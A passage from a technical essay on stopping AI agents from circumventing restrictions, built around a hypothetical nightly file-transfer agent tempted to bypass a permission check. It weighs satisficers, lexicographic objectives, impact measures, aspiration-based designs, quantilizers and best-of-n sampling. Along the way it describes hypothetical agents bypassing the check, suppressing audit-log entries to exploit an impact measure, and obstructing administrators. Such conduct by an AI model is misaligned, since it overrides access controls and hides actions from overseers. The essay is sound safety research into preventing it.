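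The permission check may also not fit the theorem, which favours circumvention only if it opens up more outcomes than compliance does. Avoiding shutdown is the standard example, because an agent that has shut down can't do anything else. But if the bypass only delivers the same files sooner, each route leads to one outcome and the count favours neither. If the bypass also gives the agent a credential for nine other folders, and the agent's goal might concern any of the ten, the count could be nine to one in favour of the bypass.

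### From most utility functions to one agent

Thorstad's objection that an agent acts on its own values also applies to the table. A maximizer that values death at 10 dies, whatever happens in the other rows. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he also considers an external reading of such results, which says that the designers or the training environment could easily have given the agent one of the permuted utility functions. He replies that this reading assumes designers have very little influence over what their agents value, and that this assumption needs an argument.

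Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. Thorstad objects that this conjecture goes well beyond what they have proved and concerns only agents trained by reinforcement. He adds that a more sophisticated agent might weigh the reasons for and against shutting down in ways the model doesn't represent.

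Thorstad argues further for the external reading in his 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. The two numbers can be swapped on paper, but it is implausible that he could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to be a criminal. Because the two papers share an author and much of their argument, the later one is not independent support for the earlier.

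This seems right, but it leaves open how often training produces the wrong goals. Suppose designers want an agent to shut down when asked, so they intend it to assign a utility of 10 to shutdown and utilities of 5 and 0 to two other outcomes. Training gives the agent these utilities 90 percent of the time, and otherwise gives it one of their six permutations at random. A maximizer then avoids shutdown with a probability of 0.1 × 2/3, or about 7 percent. The two-thirds from the counting argument applies only when training fails.

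The satisficer does far worse. With a threshold of 3, it avoids shutdown half the time even when training succeeds, because one of the other outcomes is also good enough. Overall, it avoids shutdown with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 52 percent. If designers have mostly got the goals right, a less exacting agent loses much of the benefit.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He models ignorance about an agent's goals as a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, and he assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and in those cases the theory makes no prediction. He expects it to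 predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Bypassing one permission check gives an agent far less power than that. The agent gets some files sooner but may lose its account if an administrator notices, so it isn't obvious whether bypassing the check or complying with it leaves the agent with more power.

Part of Turner and Tadepalli's reasoning carries over to a single agent with a known score. If a selection rule depends only on scores, and never gives a higher-scoring plan a lower probability, the bypass must be at least as likely as the compliant plan. This is true however weakly the agent favours high scores, and it doesn't depend on any claim about most utility functions. Making compliance more likely without changing the scores requires a rule that responds to something else about the plans.

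Designers can test whether an agent uses scores to choose between two good-enough plans by swapping the plans' scores in a test copy of the system. Suppose the agent chose one plan more often before the swap. If the rates at which it chooses the two plans also swap, it is choosing by score. If it still prefers the same plan, the agent is choosing on some other basis, perhaps the order in which the planner lists its candidates.

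## Choose among good-enough actions by a second criterion

With a tolerance of 0.01, the transfer agent may comply with the permission check, but its score gives it no reason to. Designers can supply a reason by adding a second measure, such as how much a plan disturbs the rest of the network or how far it departs from ordinary practice. The agent finds every plan whose score is within ε of the best, then takes the one that does best on the second measure. If I(a) is the impact of an action, the rule is

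minimize I(a) subject to U(a) ≥ U\* − ε

*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) uses the same two stages to make trained agents as robust as possible while keeping their reward within ε of the best. The tolerance ε is then the most performance that designers will give up for robustness.

Suppose I(a) counts the accounts and settings that a plan touches outside the documented procedure. The compliant plan touches none, the transfer through the backup account touches one, and the bypass touches three. With ε = 0.01, all three plans pass the cutoff, so the agent complies every night, which results in just under two extra late transfers a year. With ε = 0.001, the cutoff excludes the compliant plan before the agent compares values of I(a). The agent then circumvents the check every night by using the backup account, because that plan touches the fewest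 accounts and settings of those that remain.

A tolerance can also be too large. With ε = 1, doing nothing is good enough, and if even a compliant transfer counted as having a small impact, the agent would never transfer anything.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call the tolerance *slack*. In their example, a robot must push a box across a room quickly, and its designers overlooked that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug. The robot learns a penalty for such side effects from human feedback or its own exploration, then replans to minimize the penalty within the slack. They rank the task first because a user might prefer some dirt on the rug to waiting ten times as long for the box. They limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. That limit seems wise, because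 designers who put the transfer first accept that the agent will skip the check whenever complying would reduce task performance by more than ε, and exposing private files may be much worse than dirtying a rug.

They also propose that a person change the agent's surroundings, which might work better here. If half of the compliant plan's late nights happen because the check hangs, repairing the check would raise that plan's score to 0.995 and remove the gain. The compliant plan would then pass at any tolerance, including zero.

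Slack needs more care when the agent makes many decisions in a row. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that slack can make an agent fail to reach its goal. Suppose that each minute the transfer agent waits before starting lowers its chance of being on time by 0.004, and that waiting has no impact. An agent with a fresh tolerance of 0.01 at every decision will keep waiting. After 100 minutes, its chance of being on time has fallen by 0.4, although no single decision exceeded the tolerance.

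### Apply the restriction first

Designers can also reverse the order, so that the agent first discards every plan that circumvents a restriction and then takes the highest-scoring plan that remains. This agent complies, with a score of 0.990, and still complies if it discovers a bypass that scores 0.998.

Theorists call a strict ranking of objectives *lexicographic*, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that under such a ranking, an infinitesimal gain on the first objective outweighs a large gain on the second. If the transfer comes first and there is no tolerance, a gain of 0.000001 from the bypass outweighs any amount of impact.

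Putting the restriction first avoids this, as long as the restriction is a yes-or-no rule. A graded measure, such as the probability of exposing a private file, creates the opposite problem. Even a compliant transfer carries a tiny risk, so an agent that minimizes risk before anything else will never start one. Designers could set a maximum acceptable risk instead, but they would need to know what level is achievable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* lists not needing this knowledge as an advantage of strict ranking.

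The learning algorithms in that paper also have a tolerance at each stage, but its main convergence proofs require the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. For the three transfer plans, the tolerance would have to be less than 0.001. A developer who used such an algorithm and ranked the transfer first would get an agent that always bypasses the check. Ranking safety first eventually gives the right result, but the algorithms don't guarantee safe behaviour while the agent is learning.

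Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, puts four safety objectives ahead of the task: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and having a low impact. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these objectives and the task reward. Because the task reward is bounded, designers can make each safety weight large enough that no possible gain on the task makes up for a violation, so the sum can act as a strict ranking. In the transfer example, a penalty of 2 for circumventing the check would be enough, because no transfer is worth more than 1.

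An agent that falls short of the maximum can still break the rule sometimes. With the penalty, the bypass totals −1.005 and the compliant plan totals 0.990, a difference of 1.995. If the agent circumvents the check with probability p, its average total falls short by at least 1.995p, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows circumvention on at most 0.5 percent of nights. The tolerance therefore sets a maximum rate of circumvention here, whereas it set a minimum rate when the transfer came first.

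Nayebi proves a general bound of this kind for a single round of interaction:

P(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is the planner's shortfall, ε_model is the largest error in the learned total, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The designers would need a penalty of about 10,000 to bring the transfer agent down to the trusted operator's rate of one night in a million. But the larger penalty magnifies any error in the agent's estimate of whether a plan circumvents the check, so it helps much less against those errors. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning accurate safety objectives, which depends on the training data and on how well designers evaluate the agent.

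### Armstrong's limited satisficer

Whichever order designers choose, they need a measure that covers plans they haven't thought of. In March 2015, Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, tried to specify such a measure without listing everything the agent should leave alone. *Defining a limited satisficer* starts from the popular picture of a satisficer as an agent that makes little effort and disturbs the world no more than it must.

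Armstrong describes this satisficer partly by how little it should matter to an agent that maximizes an unrelated utility v. That agent should expect about the same v whether or not the satisficer exists, and should gain little by reprogramming the satisficer to pursue v. The satisficer also should not have large impacts for the sake of small gains in utility. This last property would rule out the bypass if designers could measure the impact.

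One commenter suggests the two-stage rule of choosing, among solutions above a utility threshold, the one that minimizes effort and harm to others. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. Another commenter points out the hidden assumption that disturbing the world takes effort. It often doesn't, and an agent that minimizes effort will skip the permission check whenever that is easier than complying.

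A second post, Stuart Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015), goes further and proposes that one agent design the satisficer and another have the power to veto it. The designer wants the satisficer's own utility u to be high and another utility v to be low, but doesn't know what u and v are. The verifier wants v to be high and also cares slightly about u. The designer has reason not to build a satisficer that would raise v, and the verifier will veto one that would lower it. Since v could be almost anything, the satisficer should have to achieve u while leaving nearly everything else unchanged.

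In the comments, Jessica Taylor objects that an agent could keep the *expected* value of v constant while changing the world enormously. Armstrong replies that anyone who wanted to destroy what humans value would have to neutralize humans, which would make v much easier to maximize, so the verifier's test should detect it. Taylor then describes a lottery that this reply doesn't cover. The satisficer draws a utility function at random and lets an agent with that utility take over the world, with the odds set so that almost every v does as well on average as before. A small-scale example is betting a company's savings on a fair coin toss, which leaves their expected value unchanged. Taylor suggests that the design might still be useful if the possible v's included something close to human values, but then designers would need to know roughly what those values are.

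### Loopholes in the second measure

Taylor's lottery illustrates the main objection to two-stage designs. An agent that minimizes measured impact will look for flaws in the measure, just as an exact maximizer looks for ways to raise its score. Under Arbital's account of mild optimization, an agent should get its impact fairly low and then stop, without searching through strange plans to reduce "the twentieth decimal place of the impact". A mild search might miss a slight flaw in the measure that an exhaustive search would exploit.

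Suppose the transfer agent's impact measure counts every file that a plan changes. A compliant transfer adds an entry to the audit log, which counts as one change. A plan that makes the transfer but suppresses the entry has a lower measured impact, and the agent will choose it if it scores at least 0.985. The tolerance limits only how much punctuality the agent gives up by doing this. Raising ε can make the problem worse, because it lets the agent search more plans for a loophole.

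*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* analyses a less obvious flaw in giving an agent extra reward for being able to complete future tasks. The agent has a reason not to break things, but it also has a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible. A transfer agent might prevent an administrator from deleting old files, in case someone asks for them later. The paper proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with a baseline, such as doing nothing, and ignoring future tasks that would be impossible under the baseline. If the administrator would have deleted the files, the agent gains nothing by saving them. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. It is a good repair, but designers can only make it once they know about the flaw.

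A more general reply is to make the second stage mild too. Arbital recommends combining mild optimization with a low-impact measure and a small, clearly achievable goal, so that a weakness in one is less likely to be disastrous. Designers might give the impact measure its own tolerance and let the agent choose at random among the plans that pass both tests. But this can bring back the original difficulty. If I(a) again counts accounts and settings, and a plan may exceed the lowest impact by 1, the backup-account plan passes along with the compliant one, and the agent circumvents the check half the time.

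### Aspirations instead of maximization

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid maximization at both stages. Its designs use *aspirations*, or target ranges for observable quantities. Its example is a system for managing the climate that must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. SatisfIA distinguishes aspirations from satisficing, in which more of the measured quantity is still better.

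The simplest aspiration, a single target for an average, still allows terrible plans. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out that an agent could achieve a pre-industrial temperature on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The post's algorithm instead looks for intermediate actions and adjusts the target as it goes.

It begins by working out the lowest and highest averages achievable after each action. In the post's example, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to a market, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The achievable range is therefore 3 to 6 if it walks and 2 to 4 if it takes public transport.

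Suppose the agent takes public transport. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market in time, it sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can meet this target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Whenever no single action meets the target, the agent randomizes in this way between one that falls short and one that overshoots. If it arrives too late, its target becomes 0. The agent arrives in time with probability 2/3, so its overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. The method provably meets any achievable target if the agent's model of the world is correct.

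*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this from a single number to a set of acceptable averages for several quantities at once. At each step, the algorithm shifts a copy of the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits within what a candidate action can achieve. It then chooses probabilities for the candidates so that the mixture stays inside the original set.

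A target range for punctuality alone would not protect the permission check. Suppose the transfer agent must be on time with a probability between 0.985 and 0.992. Always bypassing the check gives 0.995, which is too high, but the agent could bypass it on 99 percent of nights and do nothing on the rest, for an average of about 0.98505. Designers can exclude this by also limiting circumvention. Dima and colleagues show that an aspiration can set minimum probabilities for some events and maximum probabilities for others, so the designers could require punctuality of at least 0.985 and circumvention on at most one night in a million. The compliant plan meets both requirements, and neither has priority over the other. As with any explicit rule, the agent's model has to identify circumventions correctly.

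Dima and colleagues suggest generic safety criteria for harms that nobody has listed. One is distance from a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks. Another is *disordering potential*, the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause from a given state. They advise having the agent choose randomly among adequate actions rather than minimize these criteria outright, so that it doesn't exploit flaws in them. The probabilities are proportional to e^(−βg), where g is the combined value of the criteria and β sets how strongly they count. They argue that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

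How well this protects the check depends on β. Suppose the aspiration allows both the bypass and the compliant plan. The bypass gives the agent a credential that can open any one of ten folders, while compliance leaves only one possible next step. If nothing else is uncertain, the disordering potentials are log 10 (about 2.3) for the bypass and log 1 (0) for compliance. With β = 1, the agent bypasses the check on 9 percent of nights. With β = 6, it does so about once in a million nights. But at β = 6, a flaw that makes some harmful plan look safer by 2.3 also makes that plan a million times more likely relative to the alternatives. And if the bypass gives access to only one folder, the two potentials are equal and the agent bypasses the check half the time, whatever β is.

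Heitzig's later work also uses a soft choice, but with a more ambitious measure. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the agent softly maximizes people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This single objective is meant to lead the agent to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. A permission check gives administrators control over their files, so such an agent might have a reason to preserve the check. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops this approach, basing its measure of power on a model of human behaviour that includes what people know about the agent's actions. If the model wrongly predicted that administrators would notice a bypass and could undo it, the agent might underestimate how much control the bypass takes from them.

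## Cap each action's probability with a trusted baseline

A *quantilizer* draws its action at random from the top-scoring part of what a trusted person might do. If it draws from the top 1 percent, it can make any action at most 100 times as likely as that person would. So if a careful operator would bypass the permission check once in a million nights, the quantilizer will bypass it at most once in 10,000 nights, however high the bypass scores. Its designers don't have to measure impact or list everything the agent should leave alone.

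They do need a baseline distribution D, which gives the probability D(a) that the operator would take each action a, and a fraction q, which is more than 0 and at most 1. Jessica Taylor introduced the design in 2015. It has three steps:

1. Rank the actions by proxy utility, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the baseline probabilities, until the total reaches q. Discard everything below that point.
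3. Draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

The "top 1 percent" is a share of the operator's probability, not of the plans on the list. If adding the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts only enough of that action's probability to reach q.

Suppose the operator of the nightly transfer chooses among four plans:

| Plan | Score | Operator's probability |
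|---|---|---|
| Bypass the check | 0.995 | 0.000001 |
| Best compliant plan | 0.990 | 0.05 |
| Usual procedure | 0.970 | 0.90 |
| Late start | 0.900 | 0.049999 |

With q = 0.01, the bypass takes up 0.000001 of the available 0.01, and the best compliant plan fills the remaining 0.009999. Dividing both by 0.01 gives the agent's probabilities of 0.0001 for the bypass and 0.9999 for the best compliant plan. The agent's average score is 0.990, compared with 0.9675 for the operator, so it has fewer than four late nights a year compared with the operator's twelve. With q = 0.1, the best compliant plan fills only half of the available probability and the usual procedure fills nearly all the rest, so the average score is 0.980.

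At q = 1 the agent behaves exactly like the operator. At q = 0.000001 it bypasses the check every night.

### The cap and the hidden harm

Every action above the cutoff ends up with probability D(a)/q. The action at the cutoff gets at most that much, and the actions below it get nothing. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls this the quantilizer property. With q = 0.01, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline.

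The gain from the bypass affects its probability only through its rank. Raising its score above 0.995 by any amount would leave it first on the list, and the agent would still take it once in 10,000 nights. But a gain of 0.000001 also puts the bypass first, so even a trivial gain raises its probability by the full factor of 100. The quantilizer rarely bypasses the check because the operator rarely would, not because it prefers to comply.

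The cap also applies to groups of actions, since their probabilities add up. If the operator would use the bypass or any of 99 unchecked accounts on a total of one night in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses them on at most one night in 10,000, whereas a satisficer that picks at random would use them nearly every night. Splitting a plan into many versions also splits its baseline probability, so it doesn't change the cap on their combined probability.

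A limit on probabilities also gives a limit on hidden cost. Assume for now that the hidden cost C(a) is never negative. Multiplying the cap by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the operator's. As MIRI describes Taylor's result, drawing from the top 10 percent has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of following the baseline, and drawing from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times.

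In the earlier example, each bypass did an average of 0.5 in hidden harm. The expected harm per night is therefore 0.0000005 for the operator, 0.00005 for the quantilizer, and 0.5 for the exact maximizer. The designers can rely on the limit without knowing which plans do harm or how much, as long as they trust the operator's average. But the limit is 100 times that average, so it offers little protection if the operator often does harm. If the operator's hidden harm averaged 0.02 a night, the limit would be 2, which is more than any transfer is worth.

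*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its baseline to whatever extent it is more powerful. A commenter replies that quantilizers should be safer than agents built without a trusted baseline, and that nobody expects them to be safer than the baseline itself. The transfer agent example supports both points. The quantilizer does 100 times as much hidden harm as the operator, but once the designers subtract hidden harm from punctuality, it is worth 0.98995 a night, compared with 0.9675 for the operator and 0.495 for the exact maximizer. If each bypass did 10,000 times as much harm, the operator would be worth about 0.96 and the quantilizer only 0.49, so the designers would do better to leave the job to the operator.

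### Why no other rule scores higher under the cap

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best designers can do if they want this protection and know nothing about which actions cause hidden harm.

The first part shows that the cap is necessary for the limit on cost. Suppose another rule P gives one action more than 1/q times its baseline probability. If the hidden cost is positive for that action and zero for every other, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the baseline's. So a rule that keeps to the cost limit for *every* possible hidden cost must satisfy P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

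The second part shows that no rule under this cap has a higher average score than the quantilizer. Let M be the score of the action at the cutoff. The probabilities of each rule add up to 1, so subtracting M from every score leaves the difference between their averages unchanged:

Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] U(a) = Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] [U(a) − M]

No term on the right is negative:

- If U(a) is greater than M, the quantilizer already gives the action the highest probability that the cap allows, so Q(a) − P(a) is at least zero and the term is too.
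- If U(a) is less than M, the quantilizer never takes the action. Then Q(a) − P(a) is zero or negative, and multiplying it by a negative number gives a term of at least zero.
- If U(a) equals M, the term is zero.

The sum is therefore at least zero, which means that the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as that of P.

The result is less impressive if the designers know something about the hidden cost. Suppose they know that only plans that bypass the check do hidden harm, and they can recognize every such plan. They can then forbid those plans and have the agent take the best one left. The agent will score 0.990, practically the same as the quantilizer, and never bypass the check. Quantilizing is useful for harms that nobody has managed to write a rule against.

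### How the cap differs from a tolerance

A tolerance limits how much score the agent gives up, but it doesn't limit the probability of any action that scores well. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average score 0.0049995 below the best achievable. An epsilon-optimal agent with that tolerance may bypass the check once in 10,000 nights, as the quantilizer does, or it may bypass it every night.

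The cap has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't limit how much score the agent gives up. Suppose a harmless way of compressing the files would raise the score to 0.9999, but the operator would think of it only once in ten million nights. The quantilizer will use it at most once in 100,000 nights. The design doesn't distinguish a harmless plan from a dangerous one if both are rare under the baseline and score well.

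Designers may not be able to combine a tolerance with a cap. With a tolerance of 0.001, the transfer agent must circumvent the check on at least 80 percent of nights, so it cannot also meet a cap of one night in 10,000.

### Taking the best of n samples

An agent that can't list every possible action can approximate quantilizing with *best-of-n sampling*. It draws n actions independently from the baseline and takes the one with the highest score. Developers often do this with language models by sampling n answers to a question and returning the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

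Best-of-n sampling has a cap too. The agent can take the bypass only if the bypass turns up among the n draws. The probability that it turns up at least once is 1 − (1 − D(a))^n, which is never more than n × D(a). So no action can become more than n times likelier than it is under the baseline. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each action when no two have the same score:

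P(a) = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n

F(a) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it scores lower. The formula works because the best of n draws scores no higher than a only if all n do. For the top-scoring bypass and n = 100, it gives 1 − 0.999999^100, or just under one in 10,000.

Best-of-100 sampling and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 thus have the same cap. By Taylor's proof, the quantilizer's average score is at least as high, but the difference can be tiny. A hundred draws from the operator's distribution miss the best compliant plan about 0.6 percent of the time, and the agent then nearly always falls back on the usual procedure. The average score for best-of-100 sampling is 0.9899, about 0.0001 lower than the quantilizer's.

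An agent can get closer still by drawing a larger sample and picking at random from the top fraction q of it. With 10,000 draws and q = 0.01, it picks one of the top 100. The cap stays the same, because the sample contains an average of 10,000 × D(a) copies of an action and the agent picks each copy with probability at most 1/100. This requires 100 times as much sampling.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that sampling takes a lot of compute for what it achieves. Selection is usually measured in bits, the number of times the agent halves the range of options. Taking the best of 100 draws amounts to about 6.6 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of draws. The post concludes that developers might get more from a bigger model trained for longer. That may be right about performance, but such a model wouldn't come with a cap on each action's probability.

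Developers may also be tempted to increase n when they have the resources, which loosens the cap. With a million draws a night, the transfer agent would find the bypass, and therefore take it, on 63 percent of nights. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed the same kind of decline in language models. They sampled answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used an imperfect reward model to choose among them. As n grew, accuracy first rose above that of the underlying model and then fell, although the chosen answers had high predicted rewards. They also proved that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n passes a critical size, and proposed an algorithm that avoids this by penalizing large departures from the baseline.

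Sriraman and Block (2026) agree in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a large n is risky, but they view the method more favourably. Huang and colleagues had found that even a well-chosen n gives the best possible results only when the underlying model meets a demanding condition on how well it covers good answers. Sriraman and Block judge an agent by its *win rate*, the probability that its answer is better than a random draw from the baseline, with ties counting as half. They prove that best-of-n sampling is optimal by this measure when developers choose n well.

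Win rate seems a poor measure for the permission check. A bypass on one night in 10,000 lowers the win rate by at most 0.0001, whether it exposes one file or the whole archive, but the average hidden cost would be very different in the two cases. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat answers, where people can say which of two they prefer but not by how much.

The *KL divergence*, a common measure of how far best-of-n sampling departs from the baseline, is also an average that can hide a rare action. It averages, over the actions the agent takes, the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become, and is measured here in nats. Many papers gave it as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, for example, the true figure never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit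 as n increases. For the transfer agent with n = 100, the formula gives 3.6 nats and the true figure is 2.9. The bypass contributes less than 0.0005 of that, even though it has become 100 times likelier.

### When the score leaves out benefits as well as harms

The cost limit depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative, which means the score may make a plan look better than it is but never worse. Carey, who also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, works out what happens without this assumption.

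Carey writes the designers' true measure of performance as U(a) + I(a). The *implicit reward* I(a) is whatever the score leaves out, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. A baseline is *k-adequate* if its average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must demonstrate it properly.

If the implicit reward of an action can never exceed some limit c, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

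E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where E_Q[U] is its average score. This follows from the earlier result. Since I(a) is at most c, the difference c − I(a) is never negative, and the cost limit applies to it. Its average under the baseline is at most c + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Rearranging gives the formula.

The last term can be large. With q = 0.01 and no hidden benefits, the transfer agent has a guaranteed true performance of at least 0.98995. If hidden benefits can be as large as 0.01, the guarantee drops by 0.99, to roughly zero. This happens because benefits and harms can cancel in the operator's average. Suppose every compliant transfer leaves a log entry worth 0.01 to the administrators, and each bypass does harm of about 10,000. The operator's hidden benefits and harms average to zero, so the operator looks harmless. The quantilizer produces the same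 log entries but bypasses the check 100 times as often, for an average of −0.99 a night. Designers can reduce c by adding the benefits they know about to the score, in this case by giving credit for the log entry.

Carey's theorem requires a limit on hidden benefits. It allows a single action to do unlimited harm, provided the operator's average is acceptable. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reverses the condition, making the guarantee depend on an upper limit to each action's hidden harm.

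Carey also considers the reverse case, in which an action's hidden harm is at most c but its hidden benefit has no limit. Then the best guarantee comes from either exact maximization or imitating the operator, and never from quantilizing. In the worst case, every plan the quantilizer might take does the full harm c, while large benefits from the plans it discards keep the operator's average up. If hidden harm can be at most 0.5, the transfer agent's guarantee is 0.490 if it quantilizes with q = 0.01, 0.495 if it maximizes exactly, and 0.9675 if it imitates the operator. The designers should therefore have it imitate the operator. If hidden harm can be at most 0.001, the guarantees are 0.989 for quantilizing, 0.994 for maximizing and 0.9675 for imitating, so they should let it maximize.

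If harms and benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. An agent that departs from the baseline must take some action more often than the operator and another less often. If the first action does huge harm and the second brings a huge benefit, the two could balance in the operator's average but make the agent's average arbitrarily bad.

| What the score may leave out | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
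|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harms, benefits of at most c | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Harms of at most c, unlimited benefits | Maximization or imitation | The larger of max U − c and E_D[U] − k |
| Unlimited harms and benefits | Imitation | E_D[U] − k |

Here E_D[U] is the operator's average score. In the first row, the best value of q depends on the scores and may be 1, which is the same as imitation.

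The permission check seems closest to the first row. A leak of private files could do great harm, while it is hard to think of an enormous benefit of a routine transfer that its designers might overlook. But with q = 0.01 the formula multiplies c by 99, so even modest benefits need attention.

### Actions the baseline never includes

The operator in the example never uses the unchecked backup account, so the operator's expected harm from it is zero. If an agent uses the account once in a billion nights and each use does harm h, the agent's expected harm per night is h divided by a billion. That exceeds any given limit if h is large enough, and no multiple of the operator's expected harm covers it, because every such multiple is zero. In Theorem 6b, Carey states that a strategy's guaranteed performance has no lower limit if the strategy ever takes an action that has zero probability under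 the baseline.

A quantilizer never takes an action with zero baseline probability, because such an action can't enter the draw. Best-of-n sampling doesn't either. An agent that tries a random action every thousandth night, in order to learn, loses the guarantee. The random action may be harmless, but the operator's conduct gives no evidence about actions the operator would never take. This is true of both the backup account and a harmless compression method that the operator would never think of.

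The theorem also rules out guarantees for many agents that seem to stay close to the baseline. Suppose the agent can start the transfer at any instant between one and two in the morning, and the operator's starting times are spread smoothly over that hour. The probability that the operator starts at any exact instant is zero, so an agent that always starts at the best instant has no guarantee, even if the operator often starts within a second of it. A quantilizer draws its starting time from a range, so it still satisfies the cap.

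Carey applies this to algorithms that add a reward for imitation to the score and then choose the one action with the highest total. With a finite list of plans, such an agent does have a cap, but it may be very loose. Suppose the transfer agent maximizes U(a) + λ log D(a), where λ sets the weight of imitation. With λ = 0.0004, the bypass totals 0.9895 and the best compliant plan totals 0.9888, so the agent bypasses the check every night, a million times as often as the operator. With λ = 0.0005, it always complies. The switch happens at a λ of about 0.00046, the gain of 0.005 divided by the difference between the two plans' values of log D. To choose λ safely, the designers would need to know the gain from the best bypass, which they don't need to know for a quantilizer.

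## Choose the baseline and how hard to select from it

A quantilizer caps the probability of each action at 1/q times its baseline probability, so the protection it gives depends on the baseline. If the operator bypassed the permission check once in 50 nights instead of once in a million, an agent with q = 0.01 could bypass it every night.

### Calculate q from three quantities

Suppose every plan either succeeds at the task or fails, and the designers count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. They need to know:

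- s, the probability that the baseline succeeds
- d, the probability that the baseline circumvents a restriction
- h, the average hidden harm of a circumvention, measured in successes

To be cautious, they assume that circumventions always succeed and rank above every compliant plan.

If q is larger than s, the agent draws from all the successful plans and some failures. It succeeds with probability s/q and causes expected harm of dh/q, so it is worth (s − dh)/q per night. If s is larger than dh, lowering q makes the agent worth more until q reaches s. At that point the agent always succeeds, so lowering q further only adds harm. The best choice is therefore q = s, which makes the agent worth 1 − dh/s per night. If dh is larger than s, the agent does more harm than good at every q, and the designers shouldn't use it.

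Suppose the transfer must now finish within an hour, which the operator's plans achieve one time in 20. Suppose also that a leak of private files is ten times as bad as in the earlier example, so each bypass causes an average harm of 5. Then q should be 0.05.

Finishing within a minute is a much harder task. Only two plans are that fast. The operator thinks of the harmless compression method once in ten million nights and uses the bypass once in a million, so s is 0.0000011.

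| Time limit | q | Succeeds | Bypasses the check | Worth per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 1 night in 20 | 1 night in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| One hour | 0.05 | Every night | 1 night in 50,000 | 0.9999 |
| One hour | 0.001 | Every night | 1 night in 1,000 | 0.995 |
| One minute | 1 | 1 night in 909,000 | 1 night in 1,000,000 | −0.000004 |
| One minute | 0.001 | 1 night in 909 | 1 night in 1,000 | −0.004 |
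| One minute | 0.0000011 | Every night | 10 nights in 11 | −3.5 |

The operator is equally careful in both tasks. But to meet the one-minute limit reliably, the agent needs such a small q that the cap no longer protects the check.

The hardest of these quantities to measure is d. After n nights without a bypass, we can be 95 percent confident only that d is below about 3/n. After a thousand such nights, d could still be 0.003, and with q = 0.05 the agent might then bypass the check on 6 percent of nights. Showing with the same confidence that d is below one in a million would take three million nights without a bypass, or about 8,200 years of one operator's work.

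### The baseline must be safe when it succeeds

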